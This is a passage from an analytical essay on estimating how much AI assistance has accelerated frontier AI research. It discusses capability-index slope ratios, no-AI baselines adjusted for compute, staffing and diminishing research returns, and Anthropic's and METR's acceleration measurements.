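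WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line best predicted its scores. Models tested on it can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that labs have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. The benchmark also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress on other kinds of work may have sped up less.

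Other analyses also find a bend but differ on its size. The earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a ratio of 1.85, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1. Ho and colleagues (2025) found a ratio of 1.95 with their own version of the index. When they tested their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, so their result would be weak evidence by itself. The April study is more convincing because it tests predictions and finds the same pattern on three measures, although these overlap in what they cover.

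Both analyses that searched for a date put the bend in April 2024. AI was still writing only a few percent of Anthropic's code in January 2025, so it could hardly have doubled the pace of the whole field months earlier. A forecaster who had extended the slope from before the bend into 2025 would have found an acceleration factor of nearly 2 and attributed it to AI, when most of it must have had another cause. The most likely cause is the shift to reasoning models, the first of which came out in September 2024.

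This counts against the third premise in general, because it shows that the pace can nearly double without much help from AI, and the pace could presumably also fall.

### Why the faster pace might not last

Some forecasters expect the growth rate of time horizons to fall, because reinforcement learning grew quickly from a very small base. Suppose a lab uses 1,000 units of compute on pre-training and 1 on reinforcement learning. It can multiply its reinforcement learning compute by 1,000 and only double its total compute, from 1,001 units to 2,000. Another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would raise the total to 11,000. If capability depends on the factor by which reinforcement learning compute has grown, progress should slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total. One version of this forecast had time horizons returning to their old growth rate by the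 end of 2026 or during 2027.

If this is right, the no-AI baseline for 2026 is lower than the rate in 2025. Suppose that without AI a lab would have dropped from 15 points a year back to 8, but with AI it still gains 15. AI has then nearly doubled the lab's pace, but a comparison with the previous year shows no acceleration.

Public data don't rule this out. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the scores of the best reasoning models rise linearly by 14 points a year from September 2024 to June 2026. Over much the same period, AI went from writing almost none of Anthropic's code to writing most of it. The linear trend could mean that AI added little to the progress of public models in those months, or that it made up for diminishing gains from reinforcement learning.

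The data from that summer are weak evidence of a slowdown. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, and no model in the data had beaten it by mid-August, when the trend line had reached 164.5. The evidence is weak because Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the next record-holder ran from about 161 to 170. By mid-November, two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were at the top of the index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

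The 2024 change looks larger when measured by METR's time horizon. METR originally found that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. For models released since 2024, a doubling time of around 3.5 months fits better, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. But the doubling time only halved, so progress on this measure became about twice as fast.

The size of the change again depends on the estimate of the newer trend. METR first estimated a doubling every four months, which makes progress 1.75 times as fast as before. Chan, Winter and colleagues use about three months, which makes it 2.3 times as fast.

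Claude Opus 4.6 did not clearly depart from the newer trend. Todd placed it slightly above the trend line for tasks that it completes half the time, but well within the margin of error. For tasks that it completes 80% of the time, it was on the line or slightly below.

### One rate against several baselines

The choice of earlier period can affect the estimate more than any error in measuring the present. Suppose a lab wants to know how much it has accelerated, and its score on a capability index grew by 8, then 15, then 28 points a year over three equally long periods. These numbers are illustrative, though the first two are close to Epoch AI's slopes before and after April 2024.

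| Baseline for the third period | Baseline rate | Acceleration factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The first period's rate continues | 8 points a year | 3.5 |
| The second period's rate continues | 15 points a year | 1.9 |
| The rate keeps growing by the same factor as before | 28 points a year | 1.0 |

The first two factors are both correct as comparisons with the past, since the lab is moving 3.5 times as fast as in the first period and 1.9 times as fast as in the second. METR's comparison for Anthropic resembles the second row because its baseline period starts in March 2024 and falls almost entirely after the bend.

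The second row is the better starting point for estimating AI's contribution. If new training methods caused the first speed-up, the lab would have had them without AI, so using the 8-point baseline wrongly attributes their effect to AI. The factor of 3.5 is the product of two speed-ups of about 1.9 each, and AI could have caused at most the second.

In the third row, the rate grows again by a factor of 15/8, as it did between the first two periods, which would bring it to 28. The third period would therefore not look unusual to someone who expected smooth acceleration. Epoch AI's study doesn't rule that out, since several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the two straight lines.

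If growing help from AI has bent a curve upwards, however, extending it would project still more AI help into a baseline that is supposed to contain none. The 2024 bend came too early for this to be a serious worry, but it is one for a curve fitted to data from 2025 and 2026.

We can't tell which row is right from three growth rates, because that depends on why the pace rose the first time and whether the same causes kept growing afterwards.

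## Adjusting the baseline for growth in compute and staff

Records of a lab's compute and staff in each period can help show why its pace changed. Economists use a similar method, called growth accounting, to explain growth in a country's output. They estimate how much of the growth came from extra labour and capital, and attribute the rest to higher productivity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress the same way, as the gain in capability that growth in training compute does not explain.

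A forecaster can build a no-AI baseline by taking an earlier rate of progress and estimating how the lab's later compute and staff would have changed it.

### Doubling the pace with the same growth in compute

Effective compute is a product of two factors, and logarithms turn its growth into a sum:

log growth of effective compute = log growth of training compute + log growth of algorithmic efficiency

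In an example from Anthropic's safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. In natural logarithms, each contributes about 1.1, for a total of 2.2. Doubling that rate to 4.4 gives 81-fold growth in a year.

Suppose compute still grows only threefold in the faster year. Better algorithms must then account for the remaining factor of 27, whose logarithm is 3.3, three times the earlier 1.1. The lab therefore had to triple its pace of algorithmic progress to double its overall pace.

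The multiple is smaller if compute supplied less of the growth to begin with. If compute grows threefold a year and algorithms ninefold, compute supplies a third of the log growth and the total is 27-fold. Doubling that pace means 729-fold growth, of which algorithms have to supply 243. Since 9 is 3² and 243 is 3⁵, algorithmic progress is 2.5 times as fast as before. As long as the growth of compute stays the same, the general rule is

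speed-up of algorithmic progress = (overall speed-up − s) ÷ (1 − s)

where s is the share of the earlier log growth that came from compute. Greenblatt's conversion of 2.15x for algorithmic progress into 1.75x for overall capability fits this rule if s is about 35%.

Compute growth may also change. Each lab below started with threefold growth in both compute and algorithms, then doubled its overall pace to 81-fold a year:

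| Compute growth in the faster year | Algorithmic growth in the faster year | Speed-up of algorithmic progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2× | 40.5× | 3.4 |
| 3× | 27× | 3 |
| 9× | 9× | 2 |
| 27× | 3× | 1 |

In the last row, the lab got its whole acceleration from buying compute faster, and AI need not have helped its researchers at all.

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, which suggests that the size of an algorithmic gain can depend on scale. The sum of logarithms treats the gain as the same at any scale, so growth accounting can count the benefit of extra compute as new algorithmic progress.

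Even the contribution of training compute is hard to estimate. In the data that Cunningham and colleagues use, a tripling of compute goes with a gain of about 7 points on Epoch AI's index. According to Epoch AI, training compute at the frontier has grown about fourfold a year since 2018, and about fivefold for the leading language models since mid-2020. Compute alone should therefore have added 9 or 10 points a year, but the best score rose by only about 8 points a year before April 2024. This would mean that the contribution of algorithms was negative. Perhaps the compute used to train the record-setting models grew more slowly than the trend in those years. The 7 points also likely include some algorithmic progress, since models with more compute tend to be newer and to use better methods.

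### More researchers and more experiments

A lab can also speed up its algorithmic progress without AI, by hiring more researchers or giving them more compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues repeat the accounting for these inputs:

log growth of research effort = sum over inputs of (share of research spending × log growth of the input)

The inputs are human researchers, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI agents. Spending shares can serve as weights because a lab that spends well buys each input until another dollar would do more good elsewhere. If the lab misjudges this, the shares still reflect how valuable it believes each input is.

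Suppose a lab doubles its research staff and quadruples its experiment compute over two years, and uses no AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If staff has a weight of one third and compute two thirds, the lab's research effort grows 3.2-fold. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) instead uses Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. With those weights, the lab's effort grows 2.7-fold.

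The effect of the extra staff and chips on the pace of progress depends on how much harder new gains have become to find. But if the pace of algorithmic progress at this lab doubled over the two years, the extra staff and chips could account for the entire increase.

Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. They also cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. A lab with that split could double the compute for its final training runs by moving a ninth of its other research and development compute to them. Compute for final training runs can therefore jump in a year when the lab's total compute hardly grows.

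### What outsiders can find out

Other inputs also affect a lab's pace. The table lists the main ones and what is publicly known about each, based largely on Cunningham and colleagues' review of published data.

| Input | How its growth could pass for AI help | What outsiders know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | A larger run produces a better model without new ideas | Good estimates up to 2024, few since |
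| Experiment compute | Researchers can test more ideas, and at larger scale | Its share of compute at a few companies |
| Reinforcement-learning compute | Scores in coding and mathematics rise without a larger pre-training run | Very little, since labs publish few results on how it scales |
| Compute used per answer | The model reasons for longer and scores higher on the same test | Part of it, from what the tests cost to run |
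| Headcount | More people pursue more ideas at once | Total staff, but rarely the number of researchers |
| Data | Better examples and training tasks raise scores | Hardly any figures on spending |
| Tooling | Faster infrastructure shortens every experiment | Almost nothing |

Chan and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research, four of which would provide some of the missing numbers. The researchers also rate each metric on how easily a company could produce it and how commercially sensitive it would be.

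| Metric | What a company would report | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Researcher headcount | Number and seniority of researchers in each team, excluding product and business staff | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Distribution of compute | Compute used for each stage of training, experiments, internal agents and customers | Moderate to high | High |
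| Capital share | Compute costs as a percentage of research and development spending | High | Moderate |

Chan and colleagues want these figures mainly as signs of automation, but several of them can change for other reasons. A lab may employ fewer researchers because agents have taken over their work or because it has run short of money. Its capital share may rise because agents use more compute or because it has started a larger training run. Someone building a baseline can start with the quantities and consider the reasons later. The compute-efficiency metric is less useful for a baseline because it does not separate better algorithms from better data or larger scale.

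The distribution of compute would help most, because it covers training, experiments and agents in one set of figures. It is also the most sensitive of the four, since competitors could use it to learn a lab's resources and priorities. Many frontier companies stopped disclosing even their pre-training compute in 2024. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report such figures confidentially to governments, perhaps for publication as industry totals. Publishing only totals would protect the companies but wouldn't provide a baseline for any single company.

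Anthropic has since offered to be more open. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring three things, including compute allocation, and gives a snapshot of the company's figures. A single snapshot can't show growth, so a baseline would need at least one more, preferably from before agents did much of the work. Reviewers can see more if a lab gives them access. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's data on training compute and staffing.

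Outsiders struggle to estimate even the capital share, which Chan and colleagues rate as the easiest of the four for a company to report. When Epoch AI broke down the spending of three AI companies, it could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses.

### When compute growth slows down

Adjusting for inputs can also make AI's contribution look larger. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If a lab's compute followed the same path, its progress without AI would probably have slowed.

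Suppose a lab's algorithms improve threefold a year without AI, while growth in its training compute falls from sixfold to 2.5-fold a year. Without AI, growth in effective compute would fall from 18-fold to 7.5-fold a year, a slowdown of about 30% in logarithmic terms. If the lab maintains 18-fold growth, its acceleration factor is 1 relative to its earlier rate but 1.4 relative to the adjusted baseline. Algorithmic progress must have become 1.8 times as fast to offset the slower growth in compute.

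This adjustment matters most for baselines that include 2023. METR's baseline for Anthropic starts in March 2024, after most of the fall. However, growth in the total number of chips in use slows later than growth in sales, because chips from earlier years keep running. Cunningham and colleagues cite an earlier Epoch AI estimate that global AI computing capacity was growing 3.3-fold a year.

Industry figures are a poor substitute for a lab's own, because labs can grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips. If world capacity grows 2.5-fold while a lab's share doubles, the lab's compute grows fivefold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from a smaller share a year earlier. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

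A lab can't keep doubling its share of the world's compute for long, because one that starts with 12.5% would have all of it after three doublings. Epoch AI expects that once the top labs hold a much larger share, their growth will depend more directly on chip production. The slowdown in chip sales may therefore not affect a lab's no-AI baseline until several years later.

Figures for individual companies are better but still fall short of what a baseline needs. Josh You of Epoch AI found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending was growing threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But the amount of compute a dollar buys changes from year to year, and if newer chips provide more per dollar, compute grows faster than spending.

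Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of the computing power each lab uses, which can differ greatly from what it owns because some labs rent most of theirs. These totals include the compute that serves customers. If a lab's total compute triples from 100 units to 300 while the share serving customers rises from 40% to 60%, its research compute only doubles, from 60 units to 120.

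### Inputs that AI itself changes

All of these adjustments use the lab's actual compute and staff, which makes sense if the lab would have had them without AI. But if an input grew because AI helped with research, including that growth in the baseline removes part of the effect the acceleration factor is supposed to measure.

As Todd notes, more revenue gives labs more money for compute. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026, and Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. Most of this revenue would exist in the no-AI baseline too, because the baseline removes AI from the lab's research but not from its products. The compute that the lab buys with that revenue therefore belongs in the baseline.

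Some of the revenue may exist only because AI helped with research. If agents helped a lab finish a model six months early, the lab started earning money from it sooner and could buy more chips. Suppose a lab's compute grows threefold and its algorithms improve sixfold in a year, so effective compute grows 18-fold. Suppose also that without AI help, its algorithms would have improved threefold and, with less revenue, its compute would have grown only 2.5-fold. The acceleration factor is then 1.4. If the analyst leaves the threefold compute growth in the baseline, the factor is only 1.3.

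Accountants can't easily divide the revenue this way, and revenue pays for only part of the compute. Cunningham and colleagues note that the labs finance their spending largely through outside investment. Investors may put in more money because they expect AI to speed up research, in which case AI's expected help would account for some of the compute even before AI had helped much.

Tadepalli describes a more direct effect. AI helps researchers produce more ideas and write the code to test them faster, so each unit of research compute becomes more valuable and the lab has good reason to buy more. With Greenblatt's weights, doubling effective labour makes algorithmic progress 1.46 times as fast. If the lab also doubles its research compute in response, progress becomes twice as fast.

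Tadepalli counts the extra compute separately and so attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. This calculation shows what would happen if regulators capped research compute, since AI could then speed up research by a factor of only 1.46. But it underestimates how much adopting AI sped up the lab. The lab bought the extra compute because of AI, so the full factor of 2 is AI's contribution.

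When agents take compute away from experiments, the error is in the other direction, and the analyst overestimates the speed-up. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must therefore have been at most 1% at the start. Suppose that agents at another lab now use 20% of its research compute, leaving 80% for experiments, and that they double the effective amount of labour. If the analyst's baseline also has only 80% for experiments, the speed-up in algorithmic progress is again 1.46. But without agents the lab could have used all of its research compute for experiments, and compared with that baseline the speed-up is 1.32.

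AI's effect on hiring can bias the estimate in either direction. If a lab hires fewer people because agents do some of the work, a baseline that uses its actual headcount leaves out researchers it would have employed without AI. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could also make human researchers more valuable until it can do the whole job. If the lab hires more people for that reason, using its actual headcount makes the no-AI baseline too high.

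The timing of decisions can settle some of these cases. Chan and colleagues mention that labs plan large pre-training runs months ahead and reserve the hardware for them. If a lab ordered chips before its agents were useful, and before it or its investors were counting on the agents, the whole order belongs in the baseline. For later orders, someone has to estimate what the lab would have bought without AI, and the best evidence is probably in budgets and planning documents that outsiders rarely see.

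## Adjusting the baseline for research that gets harder

A lab's records of staff and compute show how much effort went into its research, but the same effort may achieve less each year as the easier discoveries run out. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found this pattern everywhere they looked, across industries, products and firms. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer chip density. By their count, each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

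Chip density grew at a nearly constant percentage rate for decades because the industry kept hiring more researchers. With a constant number of researchers, growth would have slowed. The number of researchers rose 18-fold over roughly 45 years, or 6% to 7% a year.

If AI research also gets harder, a lab's past rate of progress depended on growing effort in the same way. Without AI, the lab would match that rate today only if its effort had kept growing fast enough. Otherwise, its no-AI baseline is lower than its old rate.

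### The growth in effort behind a straight line

Economists describe this with an equation for the production of ideas. Chan, Winter and colleagues use the following version for AI:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is the quality of the lab's software, which can stand for its algorithmic efficiency.
- dA/dt is the amount by which A rises per unit of time.
- E is research effort.
- λ (lambda) is the response to extra effort. If it is 1, twice the effort produces twice the improvement. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work.
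- β (beta) is the rate at which research gets harder. If it is 0, constant effort produces a constant percentage gain every year. If it is 1, constant effort adds the same absolute amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, g_A = E^λ ÷ A^β. Taking logarithms and differentiating then shows how this rate changes over time:

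growth rate of g_A = λ × g_E − β × g_A

Here g_E is the growth rate of effort. More effort speeds progress up, and progress slows itself down by using up discoveries. The pace stays constant when the two terms cancel:

g_E = g_A ÷ r, where r = λ ÷ β

The ratio r is the return to research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, describe it as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. For Moore's law, if density doubles every two years, the figures above give an r of about 5. Even with this high return, maintaining the pace took an 18-fold increase in researchers.

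Suppose a lab's algorithmic efficiency triples every year, and λ and β are both 1. Its r is then 1, so its effort also has to triple every year. The table shows what happens if effort starts to grow more slowly.

| Yearly growth in effort | Efficiency gain in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Eventually |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200% | 3.0× | 3.0× | 3.0× | 3.0× |
| 100% | 2.6× | 2.2× | 2.1× | 2.0× |
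| 50% | 2.4× | 1.9× | 1.7× | 1.5× |
| None | 2.1× | 1.5× | 1.3× | no steady percentage growth |

A lab's progress falls from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.7 within three years even if it expands its effort by 50% a year, which would be fast hiring in almost any other industry.

The frontier labs' past trends come from a period when their staff grew an estimated two- to threefold a year. A lab with 1,000 researchers that kept growing 2.5-fold a year would have almost 100,000 after five years. Hiring has to slow well before then. If growth in compute slows too, research effort without AI will fall further behind the level needed to maintain the old pace of progress.

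### Testing the rule-out argument

This bears on an argument in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic accepted that a measured acceleration might not come from AI, but argued that if it detects no overall acceleration, it can be "reasonably sure" that there is no AI-driven acceleration either.

The argument holds only if progress without AI would not have slowed down. Otherwise, AI could have made up the difference and kept the trend straight. If the no-AI baseline has fallen to half its old level, a straight trend means that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 2. If the baseline has fallen to two thirds, the factor is 1.5. Just before this passage, Anthropic wrote that returns to research effort diminish over time, to explain why doubling the staff would not double the pace. Diminishing returns also make a falling baseline likely.

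The lab whose own effort grows by 50% a year provides a counterexample. Suppose AI multiplies its staff's effective effort by two after one year, four after two and eight after three. Effective effort then triples every year, and so does algorithmic efficiency, as before, so the trend shows no acceleration. But without AI, the lab's algorithmic efficiency would have grown only 1.7-fold in the third year, so on a logarithmic scale AI has made that year's algorithmic progress 2.1 times as fast.

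That factor compares the lab with one that never had AI. If the lab had instead lost its AI at the start of the third year, it would have gained only about 1.3-fold, and the factor would be 3.8. The gain would have been smaller because the agents would already have made many of the discoveries still available to a lab that never had them.

Growth in training compute makes the hidden acceleration smaller. If the lab's training compute triples every year with or without AI, its effective compute grows ninefold in the third year, compared with about fivefold without AI, so AI makes overall progress only 1.35 times as fast. The speedup cannot exceed about 1.5 times in this example, however long the straight trend lasts, because compute and the lab's own researchers would always have sustained at least two thirds of the old pace.

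So the argument is a safer test for a doubling than for any AI-driven acceleration. This helps Anthropic, whose threshold for dramatic acceleration is roughly a doubling. A straight capability trend would rule out a doubling at this lab, provided growth in training compute hadn't slowed too.

The argument also works better over short periods, because a baseline takes time to fall. In the first six months after the lab's own effort slows to 50% growth, its algorithmic progress without AI would still average 87% of the old rate. A straight trend over those months could hide an AI speedup of only 1.15x. The argument is also sound if hiring plans and chip orders show that the lab's effort would have kept up its earlier growth without AI.

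A straight trend can give the right answer even at a lab where AI helps a great deal. Suppose a lab's own effort triples every year, which is enough to maintain its pace, and AI then permanently doubles its effective effort. Efficiency grows fivefold in the first year instead of threefold, then 3.4-fold, then 3.1-fold. By the third year the lab is about seven months ahead of where it would have been without AI, but its progress is hardly any faster. The acceleration lasts only if AI's contribution keeps growing.

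The card's account of its measurements adds two more limits to the argument. The trend up to a new model reflects how much earlier models helped build it, so a straight line doesn't show how much the new model will speed up the next one. Also, when the measurement is imprecise, failing to detect acceleration is weak evidence that there was none. Anthropic's internal capability index has few benchmarks hard enough for Mythos Preview, so the model's score has large error bars.

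Anthropic's measured trend had bent upwards, so the company did not need the argument to clear Mythos Preview. It relied mainly on the judgement that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, particularly senior ones. A lab could pass that test and still get substantial help from AI, like the lab in the counterexample. Among other criticisms of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) said that the overall argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration.

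### When research does not get steadily harder

The baseline can rise for a while when a new method makes more easy gains available, because the same researchers then find more than they did before. The shift to reasoning models in 2024 probably had this effect. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that more gains of this kind may remain, because labs are only beginning to learn how to build good environments for reinforcement learning. By contrast, they think better filtering of pre-training data gave a one-time boost.

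Some gains run out abruptly because they have a ceiling. If the low-level code that runs on a lab's chips already reaches 50% of the theoretical maximum speed, no amount of research can make it more than twice as fast. Other gains stop mattering because a different part of the process becomes the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues give the case of two necessary processes whose compute costs add up:

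1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose each process accounts for half the cost, and AI agents make one of them ten times as efficient. Total cost falls from 100 to 55, so the lab is 1.8 times as efficient. Another tenfold improvement in the same process lowers the cost only from 55 to 50.5, a 9% gain in efficiency. The lab would make rapid progress and then very little until someone improved the other process.

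A constant β can't describe such bursts. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) instead lets difficulty, which it calls "frontier hardness", vary with both capability and time. It keeps this separate from the gain that better AI brings to research, and adds a delay before an improvement in AI makes research more productive. The separation is useful because a lab that reaches a hard stretch may show a straight or even falling trend while AI's help is increasing. In an easy stretch, the lab appears to get more from AI than it does.

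Agents may create stretches of harder research by quickly finding the improvements they are good at finding. Cunningham and colleagues list this among the best arguments against a lasting acceleration and note that people have widely observed it, though informally.

Benchmarks can also change the apparent pace of progress without any change in research. Once models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, further improvement barely raises the score, so progress seems to slow. Adding a benchmark that favours the newest model's strengths makes progress seem to speed up. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks the greatest uncertainty in its index. It found that another reasonable selection could give more or less weight to Mythos Preview's strengths. A forecaster who calculates r from such an index may mistake these effects for changes in the difficulty of research.

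### Estimates of the return to research

Most researchers who estimate r want to know whether fully automated research would keep accelerating. In simple models, it would if r is above 1. Estimating a no-AI baseline also requires r, but the main estimates of r disagree.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. They take both to triple each year, so r = ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1. The value is exactly 1 partly for convenience. They don't know how the labs divide their spending among staff, experiments and agents, but staff and experiment compute each roughly tripled, so they assume that total effort did too.

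Their efficiency figure comes from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covers only pre-training. They also cite an estimate of tenfold growth a year for all stages of training, which would raise r to 2.1. Gundlach and colleagues' figure for pre-training at frontier scale, 2.5-fold a year, would give an r of 0.8.

The method also assumes that the pace of progress was constant. If growing effort was speeding up progress during the period, dividing one growth rate by the other underestimates r. Cunningham and colleagues leave the case of changing growth to future work.

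Chan, Winter and colleagues take their values from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which measured effort by counting the people who published in an area of AI research. The central estimates for three areas are between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging the underlying parameters gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.4.

A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes discovery 2.6 times as fast. This is hard to believe, because Chan, Winter and colleagues expect extra researchers to duplicate some of each other's work. One likely reason for the high value is that compute grew quickly over the same years, and counting authors attributes its effect to the researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that this could bias r upwards. They also say r could be too low for other reasons, such as the omission of improvements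 made after pre-training.

Eth and Davidson cover more fields. Their central values for r include 0.8 for computer chess, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. After allowing for improvements missing from the efficiency data, they give a best guess of 1 to 4 for AI software. Most of the fields are not closely related to language models, and the adjustments are rough, though each could double r.

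| Estimate | Measure of effort | r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Staff and compute at labs | About 1 |
| Chan, Winter and colleagues | Authors in three areas of AI research | 1.2 to 1.9, with 90% intervals that together run from 0.4 to 3.2 |
| Eth and Davidson | Mostly researchers in fields related to AI | 1 to 4 |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as effort. Ho and Whitfill also tried figures for labs, with compute growing about 3.7-fold a year, labour 2.3-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. If compute has a weight of two thirds, r is just below 1 when both inputs grow. If only labour grows, r falls to about a third of that. A no-AI baseline should usually include growth in both inputs, since the lab would have kept buying chips without AI. Combining an r for total effort with staff growth alone, or an r for staff alone with growth in total effort,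 gives the wrong baseline.

Even fixed weights may be too simple. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labour and research compute can replace each other. Cunningham and colleagues consider the results inconclusive. Chan, Winter and colleagues say the answer depends on whether useful experiments must grow with the largest training runs, which nobody outside the labs seems to know. Cotra must assume some answer to the same question to estimate how much labour uplift a doubled pace implies.

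The table shows how much r matters for the lab whose algorithmic efficiency tripled every year and whose effort would now grow by 50% a year without AI. λ stays at 1 while β varies. The last column gives the acceleration factor if the lab's efficiency still triples in the third year.

| r | Yearly growth in effort needed to keep tripling | Gain in year 3 without AI | Acceleration factor behind a straight trend |
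| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 15.6× | 1.3× | 4.7 |
| 1 | 3.0× | 1.7× | 2.1 |
| 1.4 | 2.2× | 2.0× | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.7× | 2.5× | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.4× | 3.2× | 0.9 |

The same straight trend could mean that AI has more than quadrupled the lab's pace of algorithmic progress or slightly reduced it. The values at both ends lie within the 90% intervals that Chan, Winter and colleagues report.

The range is much narrower for a lab that knows its own history. If its pace was constant while its effort tripled every year, its r must equal g_A ÷ g_E for that period, which rules out most rows of the table. In the long run, the lab doesn't need r, because its pace will eventually change in proportion to the growth rate of its effort. If effort without AI would have slowed from tripling every year to growing 50% a year, its logarithmic growth rate falls from 1.10 to 0.41, and the no-AI baseline for algorithmic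 progress eventually falls to 37% of the old pace, at a speed that depends on β.

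## Testing the claim that Anthropic's progress has doubled

In 2026, Anthropic and METR used company records that outsiders lack to measure how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. Their main public measure was a slope ratio, the growth rate of a capability score in a recent period divided by its growth rate in an earlier one. The scores came from the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index.

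### From test scores to a slope ratio

Anthropic builds the AECI the same way Epoch AI builds its index, using item response theory. Exam designers use this statistical method to compare students who took different exams. Both indexes treat AI models as the students and benchmarks as the exam questions.

According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, part of an online guide to the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic combines these with Epoch AI's public data, but the two sets are only sparsely linked, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ones. A day after publishing the card, Anthropic (2026) changed the wording to clarify which index it meant.

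The method works badly when most of the benchmarks are easy for the model. On the S-shaped curve that links capability to scores, going from 98% to 99% takes about 18 times the capability gain of going from 50% to 51%. A few badly worded questions can therefore shift the estimate a lot. This is why Mythos Preview's score had such large error bars. Epoch AI has changed the statistics behind its own index partly to get better-justified uncertainty estimates, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

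To calculate a slope ratio, Anthropic plots the scores against time and picks an earlier model as the breakpoint. It then fits one straight line to the scores before the breakpoint and another to the scores after it:

slope ratio = slope after the breakpoint ÷ slope before the breakpoint

A ratio above 1 means that the trend has become steeper. The choice of breakpoint matters a lot when the newest model is far above the others. In an invented example, four models come out six months apart and score 100, 106, 112 and 118, a steady 12 points a year. Three months later, a fifth model scores 127, 6 points above the line. For simplicity, the second line in this table runs straight from the breakpoint to the newest model.

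| Breakpoint | Slope after it | Slope ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model that scored 118 | 36 points a year | 3.0 |
| The model that scored 112 | 20 points a year | 1.7 |
| The model that scored 106 | 16.8 points a year | 1.4 |

If the lab then goes back to gaining 12 points a year, its best model a year later will score 139, and the ratio in the top row will fall from 3.0 to 1.4. The high ratio produced by a one-off jump fades over the following year, but it persists if the pace has changed lastingly.

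### Anthropic's estimates from April to the autumn

Mythos Preview caused a jump of this kind. Its slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the breakpoint, according to *Overview*, another page of the same guide. Even the lowest value was close to a doubling, but a single model with an uncertain score strongly influenced all of them.

The next release, Claude Opus 4.7, was close to Anthropic's earlier trend, according to company figures that a reader quoted in a comment on the article *Over eight months of progress in two*. Anthropic had fitted a line to the eight models that made up its frontier until Opus 4.6, and the line rose by about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the line, or less than a month ahead of it, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above, or about five months ahead.

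Opus 4.7 came out so soon after Mythos Preview that Mythos Preview can have done little to help build it. Opus 4.7 is therefore weak evidence for the reader's conclusion that Mythos Preview had probably not sped up Anthropic's research enough to change what Opus could do. Opus 4.7 also scored below Mythos Preview, so it did not advance the frontier and the slope ratio stayed the same.

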